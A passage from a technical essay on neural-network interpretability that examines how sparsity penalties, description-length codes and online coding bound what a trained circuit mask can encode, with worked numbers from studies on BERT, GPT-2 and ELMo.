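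The code for the 69,748-weight mask would have to use about 0.27 bits per kept weight, compared with 9 now. A rule fixed in advance seems unlikely to predict the mask that well, so held-out accuracy is the more realistic defence for this mask.

### When the mask is smaller than its data

If a mask has fewer bits than the answers in its discovery data, it can't have memorised them all as arbitrary labels. It can still follow a rule for most examples and memorise some exceptions. With 2,500 examples that have two possible answers each, a 144-bit mask could memorise at most 17 exceptions if any example could be one, because there are about $2^{143.5}$ ways to choose 17 examples out of 2,500. Memorising exceptions would therefore raise its training accuracy by less than one percentage point.

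This argument applies only if the bit count includes everything else that training adjusts. Cao and colleagues' 72-bit mask for part-of-speech tagging holds fewer bits than the tags of 18 words, but the output layer they trained with it could store far more.

Even with a complete count, a short mask may have constructed its behaviour, as the toy unit's 3-bit mask did. The nonsense task with "is" after male names and "when" after female names shows why this is possible in a language model. Sending the answers to a thousand examples one by one takes 1,000 bits. But a receiver who can already tell male names from female ones needs only one bit, specifying which word goes with which. The frozen network already has units that respond differently to the two kinds of name, so the mask only has to connect them to the right outputs and doesn't need to store any individual answer.

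Donoway and colleagues see a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights or adds a small number of new ones. It takes few bits to bring out a capability the model already has and many to teach it a new one. They also find that methods which train only a small set of parameters start to do worse than full fine-tuning once the information learned per trainable parameter passes a threshold. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when the model already has the capability, and about one bit or more when it doesn't. They caution that they measure how much the model's predictions improved, but not how the model improved them.

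## How far a sparsity penalty limits a mask

A sparsity penalty increases the loss for every unit a mask keeps. How much this limits the number of bits the mask can hold depends on the size of the penalty per unit. In published settings, that penalty can be far smaller than the number of bits needed to identify a unit, and a mask can come out sparse for reasons that have little to do with the penalty.

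### The L0 penalty and the hard concrete distribution

The L0 norm of a list is the number of entries that aren't zero, so an L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every unit kept. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced the usual way to train with one in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, where they pruned networks while also training their weights. Cao and colleagues adapted the method to frozen networks.

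Suppose each unit stays on with some probability. The expected number of units kept is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly as training adjusts them. The error is harder to handle, because it depends on random on-or-off draws, so the hard concrete distribution replaces each draw with one that can also land between 0 and 1. For a unit with score $\log\alpha$, it works as follows:

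1. Noise: draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute $\log u - \log(1-u)$, which is positive as often as negative.
2. Sigmoid: add the unit's score, divide by a temperature $\beta$, and apply $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The result $s$ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Stretching: compute $1.2\,s - 0.1$, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Clamping: replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

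Louizos and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2/3. With a score of zero, four draws give these results:

| $u$ | After the sigmoid | After stretching | Mask entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The penalty needs the probability that an entry is above zero, and this has an exact formula. The entry is above zero when $s$ exceeds 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. The sigmoid exceeds 1/12 when its input exceeds $\log(1/11)$, so the noise has to exceed $\beta\log(1/11) - \log\alpha$. Noise of this kind exceeds any value $t$ with probability $\sigma(-t)$, so

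$$P(\text{entry} > 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\tfrac{1}{11}\right) \approx \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.6)$$

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities, or $\lambda$ times their average in Cao and colleagues' version. A unit with a score of zero has a probability of 0.83, since its entry is exactly 0 in 17% of draws. The entry is exactly 1 in another 17% and fractional in the rest.

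The number that training penalises therefore differs from the number of units in the final mask. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each entry to $1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha) - 0.1$, clamped as before. Any unit with a score below about −2.4 gets an entry of 0, although a unit just below that threshold was on in 31% of training draws. Scores between −2.4 and 2.4 give fractional entries, which still need rounding.

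### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, removed the randomness. They give each unit a score $s$ and set its mask entry to $\sigma(bs)$, where $b$ starts at 1 and grows exponentially during training. If $b$ grows to 200, for example, a unit whose score stays at 0.05 has an entry of 0.51 at the start, 0.67 halfway through and almost exactly 1 at the end. For a score of −0.05, the entry goes from 0.49 to 0.33 to almost 0. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the entries. A final step rounds every positive score to 1 and every negative score to 0.

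One reason for the change from the hard concrete method to continuous sparsification was that random masks make the network's output vary between runs, and the fixed mask used after training can behave differently from all of them. When Savarese and colleagues pruned ResNet-20, an image classifier, and allowed accuracy to fall by two percentage points, continuous sparsification removed 94.4% of the weights and the hard concrete method removed 13.6%. Both methods also trained the weights, so the gap may differ for a frozen network. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori and Pavlick, 2023) offers both methods for frozen networks, and *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses continuous sparsification to search for circuits in language models.

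### Penalties that aim at a size

With either method, a researcher who wants a mask of a particular size has to try several settings. Some methods, including Edge Pruning, aim at the size directly. In the AutoCircuit software library, the function described on the page *Subnetwork probing* accepts a target of $K$ edges and changes the penalty to

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\ \text{edges kept} - K)}{K}$$

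With the default $\lambda$ of 10 and a target of 1,000 edges, each edge above the target adds 0.01 to the objective, and edges below it add nothing. *Effective Sparsification of Neural Networks with Global Sparsity Constraint* (2021) sets a firm limit instead. It subtracts the same amount from every unit's probability of staying on, then clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps their sum within the limit. Most probabilities end up at 0 or 1.

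Fixing the target number of edges in advance limits how many bits a mask can encode. Choosing 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges takes about 6,400 bits. But the objective doesn't penalize edges within the target, so training can use all 6,400 bits without penalty.

### What the penalty charges in bits

Training minimises an average error, while a two-part code adds up the bits for the whole dataset. To compare them, multiply the objective by the number of examples, $|D|$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the fraction of units kept, the result is

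$$\sum_{\text{examples}} \text{error} \; + \; \frac{\lambda\,|D|}{N}\,k$$

When the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the summed error is the code length of the labels in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The penalty therefore adds $\lambda|D|/N$ nats for each unit kept.

Under the code by count, adding one unit to a mask that already keeps $k$ lengthens the code by

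$$\log_2\binom{N}{k+1} - \log_2\binom{N}{k} = \log_2\frac{N-k}{k+1} \approx \log_2\frac{N-k}{k}$$

Cao and colleagues' neuron masks have 55,296 entries, and their main experiments use $\lambda = 1$. Over 10,000 examples, the penalty for keeping one more neuron totals 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits. If the mask keeps 5% of the neurons, specifying one more takes about 4.2 bits. This is 16 times the penalty, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 16 for the penalty to match the code length.

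This result depends on what counts as a data point. Cao and colleagues define the average error over data points, but in part-of-speech tagging a data point could be a sentence or a word. If sentences have 16 words and training averages over words, $|D|$ is 160,000 and the penalty rises to 4.2 bits, almost exactly the number needed to identify a neuron. A reported $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states how it averages the error.

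Dividing the penalty by the number of units also lowers the penalty on each unit as the units get finer. With the same $\lambda$ and 10,000 examples, the penalty is 200 bits for each matrix kept in a mask over BERT's 72 weight matrices, but 0.00034 bits for each weight kept in a mask over the 42 million individual weights in those matrices. So a fixed $\lambda$ is weakest where the mask has the most capacity. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) also averages its sparsity term over all units.

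Lepori and colleagues don't divide the penalty by the number of units, but their $\lambda$ is only $10^{-8}$. With 9,500 examples, the penalty is about 0.00014 bits per kept weight. Their mask keeps 69,748 of BERT-Small's 12.8 million weights, and specifying one more would take 7.5 bits. The penalty per weight would match that only if $\lambda$ were about 55,000 times larger. The penalty on the whole mask is less than 10 bits, while the mask's code length is about 625,000 bits.

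Any penalty of $c$ nats per unit corresponds to a code that assigns each unit a probability of $1/(1+e^c)$ of staying on. For $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this probability is 45%. A 5% neuron mask takes about 49,000 bits under that code, compared with 15,800 under the code by count. The penalty itself is only about 720 bits because it omits a constant that is the same for every mask. Omitting the constant doesn't affect training, but it means that the penalty's value is not the mask's description length.

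### How a tiny penalty can go with a sparse mask

Savarese and colleagues tested which settings control sparsity in a ResNet-20. Changing $\lambda$ from 0 to $10^{-8}$ made little difference, so the masks were almost as sparse with no penalty. The score that every unit starts with had a strong and consistent effect on sparsity.

The starting scores affect the final mask because $b$ grows during training. If all scores start at −0.05, a unit ends up off unless training raises its score above zero, and if they start at 0.1, it ends up on unless training lowers its score below zero. As $b$ grows, the sigmoid becomes flat everywhere except very close to zero, so the scores stop moving and units whose scores haven't crossed zero keep their starting state. When Savarese and colleagues pruned a larger classifier, ResNet-50, five starting scores between 0 and −0.05 gave masks that kept between 8.2%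 and 1.1% of the weights. Lepori and colleagues tried four starting scores between −0.05 and 0.1. According to the AutoCircuit page, results with hard concrete masks can also be sensitive to the starting value.

The penalty's effect may also depend on the optimiser. Savarese and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, which takes steps in proportion to the slope, so at the start of training a penalty of $10^{-8}$ moves a score by only a few billionths per step. Lepori and colleagues used Adam, which divides each slope by its recent size. If a unit has no effect on the error, its slope comes only from the penalty, and Adam enlarges it.

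Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, which Cao and colleagues set to $10^{-8}$. With that constant and a learning rate of 0.01, one of the two that Lepori and colleagues tried, an idle unit's score would fall by about 0.002 per step. It would go from 0.05 to zero in 25 steps, well within the first pass through the data. Where the data also affect the score, the penalty accounts for much less of each step. This calculation suggests that a tiny penalty can remove idle units under Adam, but neither paper tests the effect separately.

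### Few units can still take many bits

A mask may take many bits to describe even when the penalty leaves very few units. The table shows the number of bits needed to specify which of the 85 million weights in GPT-2 Small's layers to keep.

| Share kept | Weights kept | Bits to choose them | Bits per weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5 million | 85 million | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8.5 million | 39.9 million | 4.7 |
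| 1% | 850,000 | 6.9 million | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 85,000 | 970,000 | 11.4 |
| 0.01% | 8,500 | 125,000 | 14.7 |

A mask that keeps 1% of the weights can still encode 6.9 million bits. Capacity falls more slowly than the number of kept weights, because identifying each one takes more bits when fewer are kept. A mask over these weights could keep at most eight of them if it had to encode fewer than 200 bits, the amount needed to record the answers to 200 two-way questions. A mask over the model's 144 attention heads encodes at most 144 bits even with no sparsity penalty, so the choice of units can limit a mask far more than sparsity does.

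### When noise limits information

Random masks can take fewer bits than fixed ones. Suppose the sender and receiver agree in advance that unit $j$ stays on with probability $p_j$, and training changes this probability to $\pi_j$. If the sender transmits a randomly drawn mask, as Isik and colleagues' devices did, the cost under this variational code is roughly the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

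$$\sum_j \left[\pi_j\log_2\frac{\pi_j}{p_j} + (1-\pi_j)\log_2\frac{1-\pi_j}{1-p_j}\right]$$

If the agreed probability of a unit being on is 5%, a unit that is certain to be on contributes 4.3 bits to the divergence, and one that is certain to be off contributes 0.07. A unit that training leaves at 5% adds nothing, and one at 50% adds 1.2 bits. Noise therefore limits the information in a mask when the objective includes this divergence and the network performs well with masks drawn at random.

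Rounding the mask loses the bits saved by leaving its entries random. A thousand units, each on with 50% probability, take about 1,200 bits to describe as random entries, but about 2,200 if rounding turns half of them on and half off.

Hard concrete training uses noise but usually leaves out the divergence. Louizos and colleagues derive their penalty from a code with three parts: the labels, the mask, and the value of each weight the mask keeps. They assume each value takes $\lambda$ nats and drop the mask's divergence, which can't be negative, to get the L0 penalty.

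That simplification suits a network whose weights are also being trained. When the network is frozen, the receiver already has the weight values, so the L0 penalty keeps an unnecessary term for sending them and drops the term that matters, the one for sending the mask. The objective also does nothing to preserve the noise in the mask, so training can push the scores far from zero until every entry is nearly certain to be 0 or 1.

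Louizos and colleagues recommend restoring the divergence when the mask's uncertainty matters. This also lets a researcher specify an expected density, such as 10% of units on. For hard concrete entries, the divergence must cover the fractional values as well as 0 and 1. *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (2022) uses a similar objective that includes both a penalty for keeping weights and a divergence for the mask. It treats continuous sparsification as an approximation to this objective but could not establish an explicit relationship.

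Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, put the noise in the activations instead. Their method follows the information bottleneck principle, which is to keep the information that helps predict a target and discard the rest. Each head or edge has a learned weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its activation $h$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same mean and variance:

$$\hat h = w\,h + (1-w)\,\varepsilon$$

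Training keeps the noisy network's predictions close to the full model's while penalising a bound on the information that gets through. For one number in an activation, averaged over inputs, this bound is

$$-\ln(1-w) - w + w^2 \ \text{nats}$$

It is zero when $w$ is 0, about 0.64 bits at 0.5 and 3.2 bits at 0.9, and it grows without limit as $w$ approaches 1. (The formula that the paper prints for a whole circuit isn't the sum of these terms, so the version for a single activation is safer to use.)

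These bits measure how much a component passes on about the current input, not how many bits it takes to specify the mask. Ten heads that pass everything on can carry a lot of information about a sentence, but specifying which ten of 144 heads to keep takes only about 49 bits. After training, Bian and colleagues keep the heads or edges with the largest weights and remove the noise, which leaves an ordinary mask. In GPT-2 XL, they compared circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges out of about 2.2 million, which take roughly 230,000 to 450,000 bits to specify.

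The information term improved the circuits. When Bian and colleagues replaced it with Cao and colleagues' L0 penalty on the task of completing a year with a larger number, the results were comparable for circuits of fewer than 20 heads but clearly worse for larger ones. On the name task, removing the information term made the method slightly worse at recovering the heads earlier researchers had identified. Zheng and colleagues report that IBCircuit did substantially worse than their method at finding units whose removal damages performance. None of these comparisons tests whether noise in the activations makes construction harder.

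### Sparsity as a control

Sparsity could still help distinguish discovered mechanisms from constructed ones if the constructed ones need more units. A mechanism that the network already uses may need few units, whereas a constructed one may need many deletions whose side effects cancel out. The replication of Gao and colleagues' work supports this, since the nonsense task needed about 30 units and the ordinary pronoun task only about 10. A penalty of the right strength would have ruled out the constructed nonsense circuit but kept the pronoun circuit.

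However, that comparison required running both tasks. A researcher with a single 30-unit circuit can't tell from its size whether a real mechanism would have needed 10 units or 50. A stronger penalty may also damage real mechanisms before it removes structure created by training.

Cao and colleagues ran an experiment that shows this problem. They trained neuron masks on BERT at four penalty strengths, then repeated the runs after resetting the layers to random weights but keeping the trained word embeddings. Each cell in the table gives the trained model's score, then the reset model's. The charges assume that training averages the error over the 12,541 sentences used for tagging and parsing. For recognising names, the charges are about a tenth higher.

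| $\lambda$ | Charge per neuron | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing | Recognising names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 bits | 93.4 / 87.5 | 86.9 / 54.3 | 87.9 / 68.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 bits | 92.4 / 87.2 | 86.0 / 54.9 | 84.5 / 65.2 |
| 25 | 8.2 bits | 90.7 / 86.2 | 83.1 / 54.4 | 72.3 / 57.8 |
| 125 | 41 bits | 84.9 / 86.1 | 74.5 / 53.7 | 50.7 / 57.6 |

In all three tasks, the gap between the trained and reset models narrows when $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 125, and in two of them the reset model ends up ahead. If the penalty mainly removed constructions, the gap would widen. This is probably partly because the penalty doesn't apply to the trained output layer, which can do a lot with word embeddings alone. When Cao and colleagues reset the embeddings too, the score for recognising names fell from 30.8 to 3.4 as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 25, as it should in a useful control. But the parsing score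 rose slightly, from 39.8 to 41.4.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) relied on the low complexity of subnetwork probing to keep the mask itself from learning much of the task. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. They then took sentences in which such phrases described other nouns, trained masks on some of them, and tested the masked models on the rest. Masking raised accuracy from 47.0% to 91.4% when the phrase described an indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", and from 0.0% to 57.0% when it described a subject.

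Kumon and Yanaka take the result for indirect objects as a sign that part of the trained model already implements an algorithm for these sentences. But the masks were trained on the kind of sentence that the model had never seen, and the intact model translated none of the subject sentences correctly. Without a count of the mask's bits or a control run, we can't tell whether the higher accuracy comes from an algorithm already in the model or from the choice of what to delete.

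Kumon and Yanaka's further tests had mixed results. When they erased syntactic information from the activations of the masked networks for indirect objects, accuracy usually fell almost to zero, so these networks did use features that the model had learned. But the networks also relied partly on a method that doesn't follow the sentence's structure. Masks trained on later checkpoints of the model did better than those trained on earlier ones, so the masks depended on what the model had learned, but a construction made from trained parts would depend on it too.

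## Measuring what mask training learns with online coding

Counting a mask's entries shows how many bits it could hold, but the task's labels may have determined only a few of those bits. The edge mask for the name task takes about 7,000 bits to write down, although the search that produced it used only 200 binary labels. The online code avoids this mismatch by measuring the bits needed to send the labels instead of the mask. The labels are sent in blocks, and a mask trained on the earlier blocks is used to predict each new one. The total is small if the masked network predicts well after the search has used only a few labels.

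*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows that online coding can take far fewer bits than writing out a whole network's weights. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the weights took more than 428 million bits at 32 bits each, while the dataset's 50,000 labels take 166,000 bits under a uniform code. With online coding, the same labels took 45,300 bits, using a network that reached 93.3% accuracy.

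No published study appears to have applied the online code to circuit masks. Cao and colleagues came closest, citing earlier work on online codes for probes as their reason for measuring complexity in bits, but they used the uniform code. The rest of this section therefore takes a method used for probes and fine-tuning and adapts it to masks.

### The online code step by step

The sender and receiver both have the prompts and the frozen network, as in the two-part code. They also agree on the units, the ablation, the starting scores, the training procedure and a random seed. They then take these steps:

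1. Shuffle the examples and split them into blocks, usually small at first and larger later.
2. Send the labels of the first block with a uniform code, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible answers.
3. Train a mask on all the labels sent so far. Both sides do this separately.
4. Send the next block, using the masked network's probabilities as the code. A label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the block takes as many bits as its total cross-entropy.
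5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end after $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$ examples, and $m_s$ is the mask trained on the first $t_s$ of them, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2 p_{m_s}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The sender never transmits a mask, because the receiver can run the same training on the same labels with the same seed and get an identical one. The receiver also reproduces anything else that training adjusts, such as an output layer or the learned constants in optimal ablation. The online code automatically accounts for these other parameters, which a count of mask entries leaves out.

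Every block after the first is also a held-out test, because the mask that predicts its labels was trained without them. Memorising earlier labels therefore does not shorten the code for later ones.

### Real and arbitrary tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov (2020) applied this code to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They studied ELMo, an early pretrained language model with two layers above its word embeddings. They trained a probe, a small network with two hidden layers, to give each of about 950,000 words one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they trained the same probe on tags chosen at random, one for each distinct word. They trained on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling the amount each time.

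| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but it needed many more examples to reach that accuracy, so the code for the arbitrary tags was nearly twice as long. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight of the probes were more accurate on the arbitrary tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

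They also used a variational code, with the noise in the probe's weights. It gave similar lengths. For the first layer, these were 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the arbitrary ones. Training with this code also pruned the probe, whose second hidden layer kept 35 neurons for the real tags and 260 for the arbitrary ones when probing that same layer. The agreement between the two codes is reassuring, but they don't always agree. Blier and Ollivier's variational codes for images were much longer than their online codes.

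In a second experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. The online code was longer for the random network in all seven tasks. For labelling phrases from the first layer, the code grew from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.6%.

### What to subtract from the total

The online length includes the bits needed to encode labels that even the final mask can't predict with certainty. The number of these bits grows with the dataset, so it can distort comparisons.

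Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found such a distortion when they tagged parts of speech with ELMo (*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*). With 461 examples, the embeddings had the shortest code. With about 475,000 examples, the first layer had the shortest code and the embeddings had the longest.

They proposed choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and counting only the cost above it:

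$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(i) - \varepsilon\big]_+$$

This quantity is the surplus description length, where $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new examples after training on $i$ examples and the brackets turn negative values into zero. Once the loss reaches the target and stays there, more data add nothing to it. With a target of 0.1 nats per label, the first layer needed 2,765 nats and the second 7,070. The embeddings never reached the target, so Whitney and colleagues could report only a lower bound of 40,883 nats. A related measure counts the examples needed to reach the target.

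Donoway and colleagues replace the chosen target with the final model's loss on a test set. For $n$ training examples, their excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

In their definition, the model trains on each example or batch immediately after encoding it, and $L_{\text{online}}$ is the sum of the losses from this first pass. That suits fine-tuning on large datasets. But a mask search on 200 examples needs many passes over them, and its scores may barely change during the first. Training fully before encoding each block, as Voita and Titov did with their probes, therefore makes more sense for masks.

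The excess description length can't be negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new examples. The proof requires each label to be new to the model when the sender encodes it. The label's expected code length is then the model's current loss on new examples, and the expected excess is the sum of that loss minus the final loss over all labels. Training usually meets the condition on the loss if it stops early, but can violate it if it continues long enough to overfit. When masks are retrained block by block, the corresponding condition is that masks trained on more data predict new examples at least as well on average. A small test set can also make a single measurement slightly negative.

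Random labels give an excess near zero because learning them doesn't help predict new ones. If the model gives both labels equal probability, a thousand random two-way labels take about 1,000 bits to send, and so do a thousand new ones. A final mask that has memorised its labels may be overconfident on new prompts. If it gives its guesses a probability of 0.9 but is right only half the time, each new label takes 1.74 bits on average, and the excess can fall below zero.

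*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* instead subtracts the final model's loss on its own training labels, which gives a quantity called the regret. Unlike the excess description length, the regret counts memorised labels. If a mask memorises 1,000 random binary labels, its regret is at least about 1,000 bits. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance.

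The paper also proves that the average regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters, under a code based on how often training would produce them as the labels vary. The bound requires the final model to fit its labels well without strongly memorising them. The theorem is of little use for most circuit tasks, though, because each prompt has only one right answer. The labels therefore don't vary once the prompts are fixed, and the description length in the theorem is zero.

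### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Donoway and colleagues developed their measure to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. Both can raise accuracy from the same starting point, so accuracy alone doesn't separate them.

When fine-tuning elicits an ability, the total excess description length is small relative to the improvement, and the amount per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. The total is large when fine-tuning teaches an ability, and the amount per example may rise at first. One reason is that a model may have to see several pieces of a task before it can generalise. If a task has 50 pieces and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all.

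Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in models with up to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Shuffling the labels reduced the measure to nearly zero. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, learning a related task looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and took 10 to 100 times less information.

Other work also finds that pretrained models need little information to show an ability they already have. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold 3,200 bits, less than half the number needed for the edge mask on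 the name task.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. For models that had only been pretrained, strong performance often required programs of megabytes or more. After post-training, a program of less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) could be enough. A short program, or a mask with a short description, can therefore depend on earlier training that made the ability easy to reach.

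### Two searches with the same final accuracy

The numbers in this example are invented. Two searches, A and B, each train masks that keep 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges. They use 10,000 examples of two different tasks, each with two possible answers. Both final masks answer 98% of new examples correctly and give their answers a probability of 0.98, so encoding each new label takes 0.14 bits on average. Search A reaches this level after 50 examples and search B only after 5,000.

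| Labels sent | A, bits per label | A, total for block | B, bits per label | B, total for block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 0.14 | 7 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 0.14 | 14 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 201–500 | 0.14 | 42 | 0.98 | 294 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.14 | 70 | 0.95 | 475 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.14 | 140 | 0.90 | 900 |
| 2,001–5,000 | 0.14 | 420 | 0.75 | 2,250 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 0.14 | 700 | 0.14 | 700 |
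| Total | | 1,443 | | 4,819 |

Both masks take about 6,400 bits under the code by count, so the searches can't be distinguished by counting entries. The online code is more than three times as long for B as for A. Subtracting the 1,400 bits that 10,000 new labels would take leaves an excess of 43 bits for A and 3,419 for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this kind of excess as the area between the learning curve and the loss it settles at.

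The first 50 labels in search A are binary, so they have only $2^{50}$ possible combinations. With the prompts, seed and settings fixed, the search can therefore produce at most $2^{50}$ different masks from those labels, out of about $2^{6400}$ masks of that size. The labels supplied at most 50 of the bits in the mask at that point, and the rest came from the frozen network, the prompts and the training procedure.

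The frozen network probably made A's behaviour easy to select. For B, either the network was less useful or the search used it poorly.

### What a short online code leaves open

A short online code doesn't show that the intact network uses the selected computation. The masks of the toy unit from the first section can produce seven functions. One of them, the constructed function, outputs 1 when $x_1$ is on and $x_3$ is off, which is not what the intact unit computes. It is the only one of the seven that outputs 1 when only $x_1$ is on and 0 when all three inputs are on, so a search given those two labelled examples could predict the remaining six labels perfectly.

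The nonsense task with "is" and "when" could also have a short online code, since the mask only has to connect units the model already has to the right words. By the measure of Donoway and colleagues, learning it might then look like elicitation.

A long code doesn't prove construction either. If GPT-2 Small stores individual facts in different places, as Yu and colleagues suggest, a search may need labels for many facts, even if the intact network retrieves each one the way the mask implies.

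### Training choices that change the code length

The online length depends on how well the search learns from few examples, so a better training procedure gives a shorter code for the same network and labels. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) kept training one network on new data while replaying earlier examples. This worked better than retraining by blocks, relative to the computation used, and they greatly shortened the best known codes for several image datasets. A higher learning rate can lower the final loss while making the early predictions worse. Comparisons between masks should therefore use the same optimiser, penalty and stopping rule.

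Small early blocks can lengthen the code because a mask trained on a handful of labels is often overconfident. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, encoding that label takes about 10 bits. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks beat the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't beat the uniform code's until 5,000. They reduced this delay by switching between models as the data grew. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) instead adjusts the network's confidence after each round of training.

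The order of the examples also matters, especially in small datasets. The toy search singles out its function after two labels in the best order, but after seven in the worst. Whitney and colleagues averaged over repeated random samples of the data, and researchers testing a mask search should likewise use several shuffles and report the spread.

The set of possible answers can change the result even more. If the code covers GPT-2 Small's whole vocabulary, a uniform code takes 15.6 bits per label on the name task. Learning that a name comes next saves most of those bits, since choosing between the two names takes only one. To measure what the search learned about which name is right, the code should cover only the two candidates.

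If the intact network already answers every question correctly, a mask that starts with all units on predicts well before training on any labels, so the code will be short whichever units the search later deletes. One remedy is to require the same number of units in the mask for every block and to report the intact network's code length next to the result. Each search should also restart from the agreed scores, because continuing from an earlier solution often harms generalisation in ordinary networks, and with continuous sparsification the scores of a finished mask can hardly change.

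The online code measures only what a search learns from labels. Edge Pruning trains its mask to match the intact network's outputs, which the receiver can compute from the prompts. Both sides could finish that search before the sender transmits any labels, so the code would assign no bits to it. To measure such a search, a researcher would have to train the mask on the answers alone or treat the network's outputs as labels that the receiver is not allowed to compute in advance.

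## Comparing masks with added probes

Researchers began counting a mask's bits when Cao and colleagues compared masks with probes. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form, but a probe with a hidden layer may learn the task by itself. Their method, subnetwork probing, therefore replaces the hidden layer with a mask over the network's own weights.

### Two ways to read BERT

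They tested both methods on BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, using three tasks. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Dependency parsing finds which word each word depends on grammatically and the type of relation between them. Named entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations.

Both methods use an output head, a trained component that turns BERT's activations into answers. For tagging and names, the head is a single linear layer. For parsing, it computes a score for each pair of words. In subnetwork probing, the head reads the final layer of the masked BERT, and gradient descent trains the mask and the head together. In the other method, BERT stays intact and a hidden layer sits between its final layer and the head:

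$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(UV^{\top}x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is BERT's list of 768 numbers for a token, and $U$ and $V$ are trained matrices of size $768 \times r$. LayerNorm rescales its input to a fixed mean and spread. The rank $r$ limits how many numbers can pass through the hidden layer. In the main comparison $r$ is 768, and the mask has one entry for each of 55,296 neurons.

### Scores on trained and random weights

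Cao and colleagues ran both methods on the trained BERT, the version with reset layers and trained word embeddings, and the fully reset version. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the reset ones, which contain less information to find. They also fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters for comparison.

| Task and method | Trained | Layers reset | Fully reset |
|---|---|---|---|
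| Tagging, mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Tagging, hidden layer | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Tagging, fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing, mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing, hidden layer | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing, fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Names, mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names, hidden layer | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Names, fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

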